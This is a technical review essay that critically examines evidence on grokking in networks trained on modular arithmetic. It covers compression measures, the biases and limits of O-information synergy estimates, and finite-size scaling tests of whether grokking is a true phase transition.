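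If the inputs form three equal groups, with scores of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, three eigenvalues have probability ⅓ and the rest have probability zero. The entropy is log₂ 3, so the linear mapping number is 3, which matches the number of groups.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained small networks on addition mod 31, permutations of four objects and the exclusive-or of five-digit binary numbers. The addition network had memorised its training data by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. In between, the linear mapping number fell steadily. Its relation to test loss was nearly linear, while the relation between the size of the weights and test loss was more complicated.

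This is better evidence for a slow change during the plateau than the binned mutual information, since the measure doesn't depend on bins or added noise. But it does depend on the layer. The decline appeared only when they measured from the first hidden layer to the output. From the other two layers they tried, the number levelled off soon after memorisation. A network that generalises also doesn't always get simpler. In the exclusive-or network, the number rose again after generalisation, from about 15 to about 20, before falling. They suggest that the network briefly switched from three cases per digit to four by treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) separately.

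*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measures a network's complexity by the size of a compressed copy. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the network, but no general method can calculate it. The combined size of a compressed copy and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

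The idea suits modular arithmetic well. A table of answers for 20% of the sums mod 113 contains about 2,550 entries of 6.8 bits each, or 17,400 bits. The rule "(a + b) mod 113" takes far less space and also covers the other 80%. A network that replaces the table with the rule should therefore become easier to compress.

Compressing the weights directly hardly shows this, because they are full of random detail left over from the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues first simplify the network by rounding its weights and replacing its weight matrices with lower-rank ones. They search for the combination of rounding and rank that gives the smallest file without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then apply a standard compression program. The files are 30 to 40 times smaller than with simpler methods.

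For all four arithmetic operations mod 113, the complexity of regularised networks rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. This pattern held under different limits on how much the loss could vary. Networks without regularisation memorised but stayed complex and did not generalise during the experiment.

DeMoss and colleagues regularised these networks with noise, weight decay and a penalty on the number of directions the weight matrices use. Their compression method also exploits matrices that use few directions, so some of the fall in complexity is built into the training. In theory, low complexity limits test error, but none of the networks was simple enough for that limit to be informative. DeMoss and colleagues call the change a "complexity phase transition", but they used the same p throughout, so they did not test whether the change sharpens as p grows.

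The order of events is also disputed. If compression produces generalisation, it should start first. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked the number of directions that the weights use in two types of network. This number began to fall only after test accuracy had started to rise, in all 45 runs with one type and in 28 of 29 with the other. On this evidence, the network learns the general solution before compressing it. The linear mapping number, by contrast, falls before generalisation, so "compression" may refer to several changes that happen at different times.

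### A delay without a phase transition

Two time scales are enough to produce a delay. Suppose that training error falls as e^(−ηt), that within-class variance v falls as v₀e^(−ληt), and that test error is proportional to the limit given earlier, 1/(1 + m²/v). The table shows the result for a learning rate η of 0.001, a weight decay λ of 0.1 and an initial variance v₀ of 100m². Both errors are given as fractions of their largest possible values.

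| Steps | Training error | Variance, in units of m² | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61 | 98% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 8.2 | 89% |
| 46,000 | 0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 70,000 | 0% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

By step 5,000, the network has fitted its training data, but the test error has barely moved. The variance has fallen by 39%, but this decrease has almost no effect on the test error until the variance gets close to m². The test error follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and its fall doesn't depend on crossing a barrier or on a lucky step.

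Cutting the weight decay tenfold would make both the wait and the improvement that follows take ten times as long. The curve would look equally steep only because researchers usually plot training time on a logarithmic scale. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives such a delay exactly for linear models. In these models, some changes to the weights don't affect any training prediction, so only weight decay acts on them, and the part of the test error that depends on them fades slowly. Kim also reports that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling.

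The model in the table explains a delay better than a sudden jump. Its test error takes about 44,000 steps to fall from 90% to 10%, nearly twice as long as the delay beforehand. A larger initial variance would lengthen the delay without slowing the improvement, but the delay would grow only logarithmically with the variance.

Two time scales don't rule out a phase transition either. The equations describe how quickly a network approaches its final state for one choice of settings, not whether that state changes abruptly from memorising to generalising as the amount of training data increases.

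## Whether the synergy measure detects cooperation between neurons

Clauw and colleagues' account depends on synergy, unlike the compression account. They interpret a more negative O-information as a sign that neurons are cooperating. They produce their curves from activations by ranking values, grouping neurons, searching for extremes and rescaling the results. Any of these steps could create synergy, hide it or change its apparent size.

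### What correlations show and miss

After its ranking step, the Gaussian copula estimate uses only the correlations between pairs of variables. If Clauw and colleagues averaged the neurons in each of their ten groups, every Ω they calculated at a given point in training depends only on 45 correlations.

Correlations can reveal some kinds of synergy. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise is also standard normal. X₃ has a variance of 3 and a correlation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of the other two. The correlation matrix of all three has determinant 1/3, and the three pairs have determinants of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, so

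Ω = ½ [log₂(1/3) − 2 log₂(2/3)] ≈ −0.21 bits.

This synergy is real, because X₁ and X₂ each give 0.29 bits of information about X₃ on their own but 0.79 bits together, which is 0.21 bits more than the sum. *Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (2025) shows that Ω is never positive for a set made up of independent normal factors and a noisy weighted sum of them.

But X₁ and X₂ cooperate here only in the sense that they are added together, and neither changes the effect of the other. Riedl and Rosas warn that high-order behaviour, such as a negative Ω, does not imply a high-order mechanism, and the mechanism in this example is very simple.

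The variables do interact if X₁ and X₂ stay the same but X₃ has the magnitude of a fresh standard normal variable and the sign of X₁ × X₂. Any two of the three variables are then independent, so all the correlations are zero and the copula estimate of Ω is 0. But any two of the signs determine the third, as in an exclusive-or, so the true Ω is −1 bit.

The estimate can miss redundancy too. Suppose three standard normal variables have independent random signs, but their absolute values are always either all above the median or all below it. They share one bit, so the true Ω is +1, but they are again uncorrelated.

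| Relation between the variables | True Ω (bits) | Copula estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and noise | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| X₃ has the sign of X₁ × X₂ | −1 | 0 |
| All three are large or all three are small | +1 | 0 |

This matters for modular addition because the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed performs it by multiplying sines and cosines. The product of two independent variables centred on zero is uncorrelated with either of them. Even the sine and cosine of the same angle are uncorrelated over a full circle, although knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Clauw and colleagues used a different type of network, in which each hidden neuron applies ReLU to the sum of a number that depends on *a* and a number that depends on *b*. If this network learns a similar algorithm, the copula estimate could miss much of the cooperation that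 makes the algorithm work.

The example also limits what the curves can show about pairwise metrics. Clauw and colleagues hypothesise that grokking comes from collective interactions that pairwise metrics cannot quantify. This is right about pairwise mutual information, which ignores the sign of a correlation. Three normal variables have an Ω of +0.06 bits if every pairwise correlation is 0.4, and −0.30 bits if every one is −0.4, although each pair has 0.13 bits of mutual information in both cases. Pairwise mutual information therefore does not distinguish the redundant triple from the synergistic one.

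A table of signed correlations contains everything the estimator uses. The synergy curves may summarise those correlations usefully. The network may also have interactions that correlations miss, but the curves can't be evidence of them, because the estimator discards that evidence before calculating Ω.

### Tied zeros

Ranking a neuron's values is straightforward when they all differ, but a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its total input is negative, so thousands of its values can be tied. Ince and colleagues base their method on a theorem that guarantees a unique copula only when every variable is continuous, and the output of a neuron with many zeros is not continuous. The estimate then depends on how the software ranks tied values.

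For example, a program might rank tied values by their position in the list. Every neuron's activations are listed in the same input order, so the program would rank the zeros of different neurons in the same order. Two unrelated neurons that are each silent on a random half of the inputs would appear to have a correlation of about 0.09. If they were silent on 80% of the inputs, it would be about 0.37, and ten such neurons would have an estimated Ω of about +1.2 bits instead of 0. Breaking ties at random would avoid this false redundancy, but would also weaken real correlations.

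The problem is smaller if each variable is the average of many neurons, since the average is zero only when all of them are silent. With 250 neurons in ten groups, that should be rare for a group of typical size, but it could still affect very small groups. The effect could also change during training if neurons become silent on more inputs. Clauw and colleagues do not describe how they handled ties, so the size of the error is unknown. Anyone repeating the experiment could check whether ties matter by adding a little random noise to the activations before ranking them.

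### How common negative values are

A negative Ω is common even in random systems, which makes it weaker evidence of cooperation between neurons. *Statistical Dark Matter* (October 2026), by Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, including Marinazzo, who also worked on the grokking study, finds that about 63% of all possible correlation structures for three normal variables have a negative Ω. The proportion is even higher in larger random systems. With eight normal variables, the researchers needed more than 1,000 random draws to find one system with a positive Ω. Their formula gives an average Ω of about −0.6 bits for three variables and −10 bits for ten.

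But the result depends on how one draws a random system. For three binary variables with random pairwise couplings, synergy dominates in only 45% of systems. The draws with eight normal variables also produce very strong dependence. On average, seven of the variables together account for seven-eighths of the variance of the remaining one.

In an untrained network, by contrast, two hidden neurons are correlated only to the extent that their random weights happen to align. Each neuron has 97 weights for a and 97 for b, so a typical correlation would be about 0.07, ignoring the effect of ReLU. Ten such neurons would usually have an Ω within about 0.01 bits of zero. The 1,000-to-one figure therefore can't be applied directly to neurons. Liardi and colleagues also say it is unknown whether real systems are as synergistic as random ones.

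Once ten variables depend strongly on each other, a negative Ω needs no special explanation. Ω can also become more negative without any new cooperation. In the example where X₃ is a noisy sum, reducing the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.01 lowers Ω from −0.21 to −2.8 bits, although the variables still combine in the same way. A rise in synergy during training could have a similar cause. A useful baseline would therefore match the overall strength of the correlations in the trained network and randomise only their pattern.

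Two other findings by Liardi and colleagues favour the synergy account. First, they generated data with interactions among three or more variables and fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. The fitted models had a higher Ω and less total dependence than the original data, which suggests that they had lost synergy, and the loss grew with the number of variables. A Gaussian copula is a model of this type, so the curves may understate the synergy in the network. However, this tendency was observed in simulated data and may not hold for every system.

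Second, they proved that Ω can't be negative if the variables form a tree, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other (a chain, for example). So a reliable negative Ω rules out some simple explanations, because the dependence among the groups of neurons must be more complicated than a tree. But one variable being a plain sum of others is enough to make it so.

### Grouping, searching and rescaling

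Clauw and colleagues group similar neurons together before they measure redundancy, so they measure only the redundancy that remains between groups. Suppose the 250 neurons are 25 copies of each of ten independent signals. The layer is extremely redundant, but a sensible grouping puts each set of copies together, and the ten group averages have an Ω of 0.

By default, the clustering software compares neurons by the Euclidean distance between their activations, which depends on the size of the activations as well as their pattern. Two neurons with small activations and unrelated patterns can be closer together than two neurons with large activations that have the same pattern at different strengths. Since weight decay can shrink some neurons' activations more than others, a neuron could change groups because its activations have become smaller, even if it still responds to the same inputs.

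The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers recomputed the groups at each measurement. If they did, the ten variables may differ from one point in training to the next. Regrouping can change the sign of Ω even when the activations stay the same. For example, six neurons could be two copies of each variable in the noisy-sum example, rescaled to equal variance. Putting each pair of copies together gives three groups with an Ω of −0.21 bits. Grouping X₁ with X₂, X₂ with X₃, and X₃ with X₁ gives +0.42 bits. A clustering program would not produce the second grouping when the copies are exact, but real neurons are not exact copies, and the best grouping can change during training.

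Keeping the groups fixed would avoid this problem but create another, because neurons that are similar at the start of training may be very different later. The best approach is probably to calculate the curves both ways and with different numbers of groups. If the first peak in synergy appears every time, the grouping is unlikely to be its cause.

The reported synergy cannot be negative because the search for extremes includes pairs. A layer in which every larger subset is redundant would get a synergy of 0, the same as a layer of independent neurons.

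The search also tends to favour large subsets when synergy dominates, because Ω can reach more extreme values with more variables. In the random systems of Liardi and colleagues, the average Ω is about 18 times as negative for ten variables as for three. Clauw and colleagues report that the most synergistic subset grows during the emergence phase, and they interpret this as a growing subnetwork. But a general increase in dependence across the layer could have the same effect. Comparing subsets of the same size, or each value with a random baseline for that size, would help separate the two explanations.

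Rescaling makes these effects difficult to judge. A curve of purely random fluctuations would also run from 0 to 1, so a plot from a control network could look just as dramatic as the original. I would first ask for the unscaled curves, in bits. A first peak of 1 bit would be far above the level expected in an untrained network, while a peak of 0.01 bits would not.

### Finite samples

Small samples can also make independent variables appear synergistic. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated three independent variables, sorted the values of each into equally full bins and estimated Ω, which should have been 0. With 10,000 samples and 50 bins, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, more than halfway to the lowest possible value of −5.64.

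This happens because three variables with 50 bins each have 125,000 possible combinations, and 10,000 samples can cover at most 8% of them. The sample therefore looks less varied than the distribution it came from, and the estimate of the three variables' joint entropy is too low. Ω is then too low as well, because this entropy enters it with a positive sign. For K bins per variable, the bias was worst when the number of samples was between K² and K³. Fully synergistic triples had the opposite bias, towards redundancy, and fully redundant ones had almost none once there were at least as many samples as bins.

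The bias can affect real studies. When Gehlen and colleagues analysed health data from 1,684 people using 10 bins, most triples had a negative Ω. But the most common value was close to −0.38 bits, the average for simulated independent variables with the same number of samples and bins, so most of the apparent synergy was probably not real.

These numbers don't apply to the grokking study, because Clauw and colleagues did not use bins. Gehlen and colleagues note that calculating Ω directly from continuous data avoids this bias. A Gaussian estimate for ten variables needs only 45 correlations, and the network's training set has about 3,763 sums. Liardi and colleagues' formula gives an average bias of about −0.000006 bits for normal variables. For independent variables, the random error would typically be around 0.0001 bits. If the researchers used all 9,409 sums, the correlations would have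 no sampling error, because there are no other inputs.

The answer is different if they kept all 250 neurons and treated each group as a block. For ten blocks of 25 neurons and 3,763 sums, the same kind of calculation gives a bias of about −0.1 bits, which would be a problem if the synergy in the curves is also a fraction of a bit. The bias would shift all points on a curve about equally as long as the groups stayed the same size, so it could not produce a peak unless the grouping changed. Ince and colleagues give a correction that removes most of this kind of bias.

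Finite samples are therefore a minor concern if each group is one variable, and a moderate one if each group is a block. In either case, the assumption that correlations are enough is a much bigger concern, and a larger sample would not address it.

### Synergy without the answer

Because Ω has no target, even a perfect estimate could not show whether the neurons' synergy helps with the task. For example, if three groups of neurons represent a, b and the task's answer, (a + b) mod 97, their true Ω is about −6.6 bits. If the third group represents (a − b) mod 97 instead, Ω is exactly the same.

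For the same reason, the curves of Clauw and colleagues do not show that the network meets Riedl and Rosas's criterion for emergence. The neurons could still have plenty of synergy about the answer, but measuring it would require a different calculation.

One option is to add the answer to the group and see how much Ω changes. Bounoua and colleagues use such differences to find out whether a variable contributes mainly redundancy or synergy. The answer can't simply go through the ranking step, however, because the ranks would treat 0 and 96 as opposite extremes although they are neighbours in arithmetic mod 97. Ince and colleagues offer a version of their method for this situation. It compares the entropy of the activations over all inputs with their average entropy among inputs that have the same answer:

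I(Z; Y) = H(Z) − Σ p(y) H(Z | Y = y).

An experimenter could calculate this for each group of neurons and for all ten together. The training set has only about 39 sums for each answer, so without a bias correction, ten variables would inflate the estimate by about 1 bit. That is large compared with the answer's 6.6 bits, but the correction is simple, and using all 9,409 sums would also reduce the bias.

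Including the answer does not fully solve the problem, because memorisation can also involve synergy. A network that stores the answer to 60 + 50 must use both numbers, just like a network that has learned to add. Synergy about the training answers could therefore rise while the network memorises. Training the same network on random answers could test this, because it could still memorise them but would have no rule to learn. If synergy had the same early peak, the peak would not be a sign of a generalising subnetwork.

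### Controls and other estimators

The timing of the curves is their best defence. A constant error, such as a fixed bias towards synergy, could make all the values too high or too low, but it could not make synergy rise when test loss peaks, fall, and then rise again before test accuracy does. An error could produce this pattern only if it changed at the right times. Regrouping and tied zeros might cause such an error, but nobody has shown that they do. Clauw and colleagues also found an early peak in all three settings that led to generalisation.

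The paper reports no shuffled or untrained control. Shuffling each variable's activations separately across the inputs would destroy all dependence between variables while keeping each one's distribution. Running the same search on the shuffled data would show how much synergy chance alone produces. With ten averaged groups, this level should be far below a hundredth of a bit, so almost any real correlation would pass the test.

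An untrained network is a harder test, because its neurons share inputs and it has the same architecture as the trained network. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of language models that found a set of especially synergistic components after training but not in randomly initialised networks. That study used a different measure of synergy, based on pairs of components, but the same comparison would take little compute for a network with 250 hidden neurons. Clauw and colleagues could make it using the first point on their curves if they published the values in bits.

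Riedl and Rosas also recommend reporting the total amount of dependence next to Ω. This total is the sum of C and B, whose difference is Ω, and can be computed from the same entropies. If Ω falls while the total rises, synergy has probably grown, but if both fall, the neurons may only have become less redundant. They also recommend testing the whole procedure on systems where the answer is known, including exclusive-or. A Gaussian copula would fail the exclusive-or test, although they list it as an acceptable option for activations that are not normally distributed, with a warning that it may be inaccurate.

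Estimators that do not assume a Gaussian copula could test for interactions that correlations do not detect. Ince and colleagues discuss methods based on the distances between neighbouring samples. These have little bias, but their estimates often vary a lot from sample to sample and take much more computation. The neural estimator of Bounoua and colleagues gave accurate results on simulated systems of up to ten variables, including mixtures of redundancy and synergy. But they trained it on 100,000 samples, more than ten times the number of sums available with p = 97. Using p = 317 would provide 100,489 sums, but the network being studied would have a larger task to learn.

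A more flexible estimator also needs added noise, because the network is deterministic. If each of the ten groups has a different activation for every input, the true Ω is 8 × 13.2 ≈ 106 bits of redundancy both before and after grokking. With a fixed amount of noise on every variable, Ω can change during training. An experimenter could then estimate Ω from the same noisy activations with both the flexible estimator and the Gaussian copula. The difference would reflect dependence between the groups that correlations don't capture. If the flexible estimate became much more negative than the copula estimate before test accuracy rose, and did not do so in a network trained on random answers, this would be good evidence for the kind of cooperation that Clauw and colleagues describe.

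## Whether the change sharpens with system size

Clauw and colleagues studied networks of only one size, so their results could not settle whether grokking is a phase transition, even if their estimate of synergy were perfect.

### Why one size is not enough

Suppose networks memorise when they train on a small fraction of the sums and generalise when they train on a large one. The outcome changes over a window of fractions in between. The table gives the width of this window in two invented cases.

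| p | Phase transition: 4.85/p | Crossover: 0.03 + 1.94/p |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 397 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.030 |

An experiment at p = 97 alone would show the same window width in both cases. Adding p = 397 helps distinguish them less than one might expect, because the window narrows in both. The narrowing continues at larger p in only one of them.

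Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form of the test. Near a critical value λ_c of the control parameter λ, the curves for systems of different size s should all follow a single function F,

A(λ) ≈ F[(λ − λ_c) s^(1/ν)],

apart from corrections that fade as s grows. The width of the change is then proportional to s^(−1/ν). In the phase transition in the table, s is p and ν is 1.

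Finite-size scaling requires a control parameter, an order parameter and a size variable, such as the number of atoms in a magnet. Physicists usually also check the Binder cumulant and the susceptibility.

### Crossing curves and growing fluctuations

The Binder cumulant describes the shape of the order parameter's distribution. If m is the order parameter and angle brackets are averages over many measurements, it is

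U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

Rescaling m doesn't change U, so U depends only on the shape of m's distribution. In a large magnet well above its critical temperature, m is normally distributed around zero, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. Well below it, m is close to +M or −M, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U = 2/3. U gets closer to these two values in larger magnets, which makes their curves steeper. At the critical temperature, the distribution has the same shape in every large magnet, so the curves cross there.

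In practice, the curves for each pair of system sizes cross at a slightly different place, and for a phase transition these crossings have to converge as the systems grow. *Information-Driven Phase Transition on Weighted Graphs with Spontaneous Dimensional Sensitivity* (2026), a physics study, reports crossings that spread apart instead and interprets this as a crossover. Small systems can also mislead, so *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) uses only lattices large enough for the scaling formulas to apply.

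The susceptibility measures fluctuations. For a magnet of N atoms it is proportional to

χ = N (⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²),

or N times the variance of m. If the atoms flip independently, the variance is 1/N and χ = 1. If they flip in blocks of k atoms, the variance is k/N and χ = k. So χ is roughly the number of atoms that move together. In a crossover, the blocks stop growing at some size and the peak of χ levels off. At a phase transition, the peak keeps growing with the magnet.

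The Binder cumulant can also help identify a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. Near the jump, a system may be disordered (m ≈ 0) in most measurements and ordered (m ≈ ±M) in a fraction q of them. Then U = 1 − 1/(3q), which is negative when q is below one third. The distribution of m should also have separate peaks.

### The test on modular addition

Bi and colleagues applied these diagnostics to grokking, with p as the size variable and the fraction of sums in the training set as the control parameter. Increasing p enlarges the task without changing the network's design or training settings, whereas making the network wider or deeper would have changed the kind of model.

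*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives theoretical support for using the amount of data as the control parameter. In its theory, each neuron climbs an energy function whose peaks are the features it can learn. Whether those features generalise depends on whether the training set contains enough sums.

The order parameter comes from the network's last hidden layer, which has 128 numbers per input. Bi and colleagues recorded this layer's activity on up to 7,600 unseen sums and calculated how much it varied in each direction. They then took

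m = ln (variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others).

The value of m is 0 when five directions hold half of the variance and 2.2 when they hold 90%. It should rise when the network replaces scattered, memorised responses with a few sine and cosine waves.

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. At each combination, the researchers trained 50 transformers from different random starting weights, for a total of 6,500 networks. A follow-up used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, adding 3,300 networks. For each network, the researchers averaged m over the last 40 measurements, which cover about 1,000 training steps.

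The curves of m against the training fraction became steeper as p grew. The other results were:

| Diagnostic | 13 primes, 53–251 | 6 primes, 149–397 |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

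Bi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the peak of the susceptibility: a power of p, which grows without limit, and a multiple of 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the two using the AIC (Akaike information criterion), which scores how well a formula fits, with a penalty for each adjustable constant. Both formulas have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on how well they fit. If each prime supplied one data point, the squared error of the formula that levels off was about 2.4 times that of the power of p in the first sweep and about 16 times in the follow-up. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first sweep, with AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7.

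The researchers conclude that the change behaves like a phase transition rather than a smooth crossover, but they could not determine its order. The negative Binder value suggests a first-order transition. However, a first-order transition should produce two peaks in the distribution of m across the 50 networks, and they found only one at every setting they checked.

### How strong the evidence is

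This is the most careful test so far, and it could have failed at several points. The steepening is the easiest result to trust because it is visible without any fitting. But as the invented example shows, a crossover can also steepen over a limited range, and the largest prime in the study is only 7.5 times the smallest.

The range of primes is too small to measure how fast the window narrows. Bi and colleagues got values of 1/ν from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which pair of primes they compared. Between p = 53 and p = 397, the window would shrink by a factor of 2.7 if 1/ν were 0.5 and by a factor of about 420 if it were 3.0. They regard these fits as unreliable and don't use them in their main argument.

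The crossings have a subtler problem. For a magnet, m = 0 has a physical meaning, since equal numbers of atoms point each way. In this study, zero means that five directions hold exactly half the variance, which is only a convention. If the researchers had compared the average variance per direction, every m would have been larger by ln(123/5) ≈ 3.2. For normally distributed values with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

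U = (2/3) [μ² / (μ² + σ²)]².

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, U is 0.03. Adding 3.2 to every value raises it to 0.58, although the networks are the same. The crossings could therefore move or disappear under an equally reasonable definition. Bi and colleagues found consistent crossings when they used three directions instead of five, but a weaker result when they used ten. They also set aside crossings outside the main cluster.

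The same formula helps interpret the negative Binder values. A normal distribution can't produce a negative value, so some networks must have had values of m much further from zero than the rest. If 49 of the 50 networks have an m near 0 and one has a large value, U is about −16. A few outliers could therefore explain why U was negative even though the distribution had one peak.

The susceptibility avoids this problem because the variance doesn't depend on where zero is. However, Bi and colleagues multiplied the variance by the number of networks, which was always 50, instead of by the system's size. They argue that the multiplier doesn't affect whether the peak grows or levels off. That is true of a constant multiplier, but the multiplier used for a magnet grows with the magnet's size. At a continuous transition, the variance of m normally shrinks as the system grows, and only its product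 with N increases. At a first-order transition, the variance approaches a constant.

The standard theory therefore doesn't predict a variance that grows as a power of p for either type. The variance may grow this way because m covers a wider range when p is larger. If half the networks have one value and half have another, doubling the gap between the values quadruples the variance without making the change sharper. Bi and colleagues mention that the curves for the largest primes shift upward as well as steepening. Dividing the variance by the square of the gap in m between memorising and generalising networks would correct for the wider range.

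The crossover formula is also easy to improve on, because a multiple of 1 − e^(−bp) never grows faster than in proportion to p. It would also fit poorly if the fluctuations in a real crossover grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off around p = 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only this simple alternative.

### Whether p is the right measure of size

Raising p also reduces how often the network sees each training sum, because every training step used 512 sums and training lasted at most 40,000 steps. With 40% of the sums in the training set, a network that trains for the full period sees each training sum more than 10,000 times at p = 53 but only about 320 times at p = 397. The limit on training time could therefore push the apparent boundary towards higher training fractions as p grows.

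There may be no fixed critical fraction. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that methods with fixed features need a constant fraction of all the sums to learn modular addition, but finds that networks meeting certain conditions generalise far better. If the number of sums a network needs grows more slowly than p², the required fraction falls towards zero as p grows. Growth as p^(5/3), for example, would halve the fraction between p = 53 and p = 397. Bi and colleagues saw no significant drift in either sweep, but the limit on training time could have hidden a fall.

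The boundary also depends on the network. For p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30–50% of the sums and immediate generalisation from 60%, but no generalisation within 40,000 passes at 10% or 20%. This puts their boundary between 20% and 30%, well below 39%. Estimates also differed within Bi and colleagues' first sweep, which gave 0.411 for addition and 0.465 for subtraction. Subtraction is addition with the second number's symbols relabelled, so this gap must come from how the network handles its inputs or from estimation error.

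A bigger difficulty is that the delay itself may disappear as p grows. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on half of the table for modular division. They measured how long each network took to generalise, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equally large table of random answers. Delayed generalisation became consistent at around the network size where memorising became faster than generalising. A larger p means more to memorise, and from fitted formulas they predicted that beyond p ≈ 168 no network size would produce a delay in every run. At p = 197 and p = 199, none of the sizes they tried produced a delay in all ten runs.

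*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) reports a similar trend. When its networks finished memorising, their test accuracy was already about 76% at p = 97, compared with 38% for primes between 23 and 41.

A boundary between memorising and generalising could survive in the limit of large p even if the delay between them disappeared. The phase transition would then occur as the amount of training data varies, and the late jump known as grokking would be a feature of small systems. Bi and colleagues took their measurements at the end of training, so their results can't show whether the jump over time gets sharper as p grows.

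### Sharpening over training time

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* tests whether the jump in accuracy during training sharpens with system size. In 350 runs across seven values of p, the researchers recorded when each network reached 50% test accuracy. They divided the standard deviation of these times by the mean and found that the ratio shrank as p^(−1/ν), with ν = 1.40. Doubling p therefore cut the relative spread by about 39%. The average accuracy curves for different p also overlapped after rescaling, with the best match at ν = 1.50.

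However, the runs could reach 50% accuracy at more similar times as p grows even if each individual rise stayed just as gradual. Every run used a different random half of the sums, and because the number of training sums grows as p², chance differences between the halves should matter less at large p. The average curve would also become steeper, because differences in timing would blur it less. Measuring how long each run takes to go from 10% to 90% accuracy would distinguish sharper individual rises from closer timing between runs.

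The paper also derives ν from the connections between neurons and gets 1.444, which is within about 3% of the measured 1.40. The derivation relies on a regression with 65 data points, but one has full weight, two have 0.21, two have 0.05 and the rest have almost none. The close match could therefore be partly luck.

### Gradient avalanches

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varies the size of the network instead of the task. The method borrows a model of earthquakes to measure how the gradients of different weights are related:

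1. Treat the network's N weights as points in a random graph, each with the size of its current gradient.
2. Let every weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% pass 30% of it to its neighbours.
3. Repeat for any weights that are now above the same threshold, for up to 20 rounds.
4. Count how many times a weight passed something on. This is the size of the avalanche.

The largest avalanche, s, grows with the size of the network roughly as

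s ∝ N^D,

and Wang calls D the effective dimension. Random, unrelated gradients give D ≈ 1. In networks learning exclusive-or, with N between 81 and 2,001, D rose from about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to about 1.20 after it. Going from the smallest network to the largest would make the biggest avalanche about 18 times as large before the jump and 47 times as large after it.

Wang interprets the crossing of D = 1 as a phase transition. But exclusive-or has only four inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there were no unseen inputs to generalise to. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), Wang applied the method to modular addition with p = 59, where networks do generalise well after fitting the training data, and this time D fell, from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang proposes that D = 1 is a critical value that different tasks approach from different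 sides. With only one task on each side, though, the data also fit the simpler idea that D changes when a network's gradients change.

Wang describes the change in D as continuous, which doesn't rule out a phase transition because some phase transitions are continuous. A plot of D over time can't show whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems, because calculating D requires comparing networks of all sizes and so produces only one curve. Splitting each run at its jump and averaging D on either side gives two clearly different values, but a slow, steady drift would also produce this difference.

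Another problem is that the definition of an avalanche bounds s. About a tenth of the weights are above the threshold at the start, and there are at most 20 rounds, so s always lies between roughly 0.1N and 20N. A power law can stay within those limits for all N only if D is exactly 1. The values 0.90 and 1.20 must therefore be trends that hold only over a limited range of sizes, and the difference between them would disappear in the limit of infinite N, where a phase transition is defined. The avalanches may still be a useful description of how gradients change during training. A better test of sharpening would plot s/N over time for each network size and check whether the curves get steeper as N grows.

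### The same test with synergy

An experimenter could test the claim of Clauw and colleagues by repeating the sweep of Bi and colleagues and calculating O-information at the end of each run. The values would have to stay in bits, because rescaling would erase the differences between sizes. The number of groups of neurons and the number of inputs should also be the same for every p. At p = 53, training on 40% of the sums leaves only 1,686 unseen, so the calculation could use at most about that many inputs at any size.

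The Ising model gives some idea of what to expect. In simulations by Marinazzo and colleagues, synergy peaked in the disordered phase and redundancy peaked at the critical temperature. Earlier work with a smaller magnet of 128 × 128 atoms had also found the synergy peak there, in the disordered phase, and Marinazzo and colleagues argue that its position is not a finite-size effect. Because synergy is highest at an intermediate temperature instead of being small in one phase and large in the other, it is not an order parameter in the usual sense.

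Binder crossings may not be the right test for this kind of quantity. According to Marinazzo and colleagues, earlier simulations found that the slopes of related information measures seemed to grow without limit near the Ising model's critical temperature. The equivalent for grokking would be redundancy and synergy curves that kept getting steeper at some training fraction as p increased. Slopes that levelled off would indicate a crossover. If the analogy with the Ising model holds, redundancy should peak near that fraction and synergy should peak at a lower one, where networks still memorise.

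This would test whether synergy changes sharply with the amount of data. Clauw and colleagues claim a change during training, so they would also need to follow individual runs at each p and check whether the rise in synergy takes up a shrinking share of training time.

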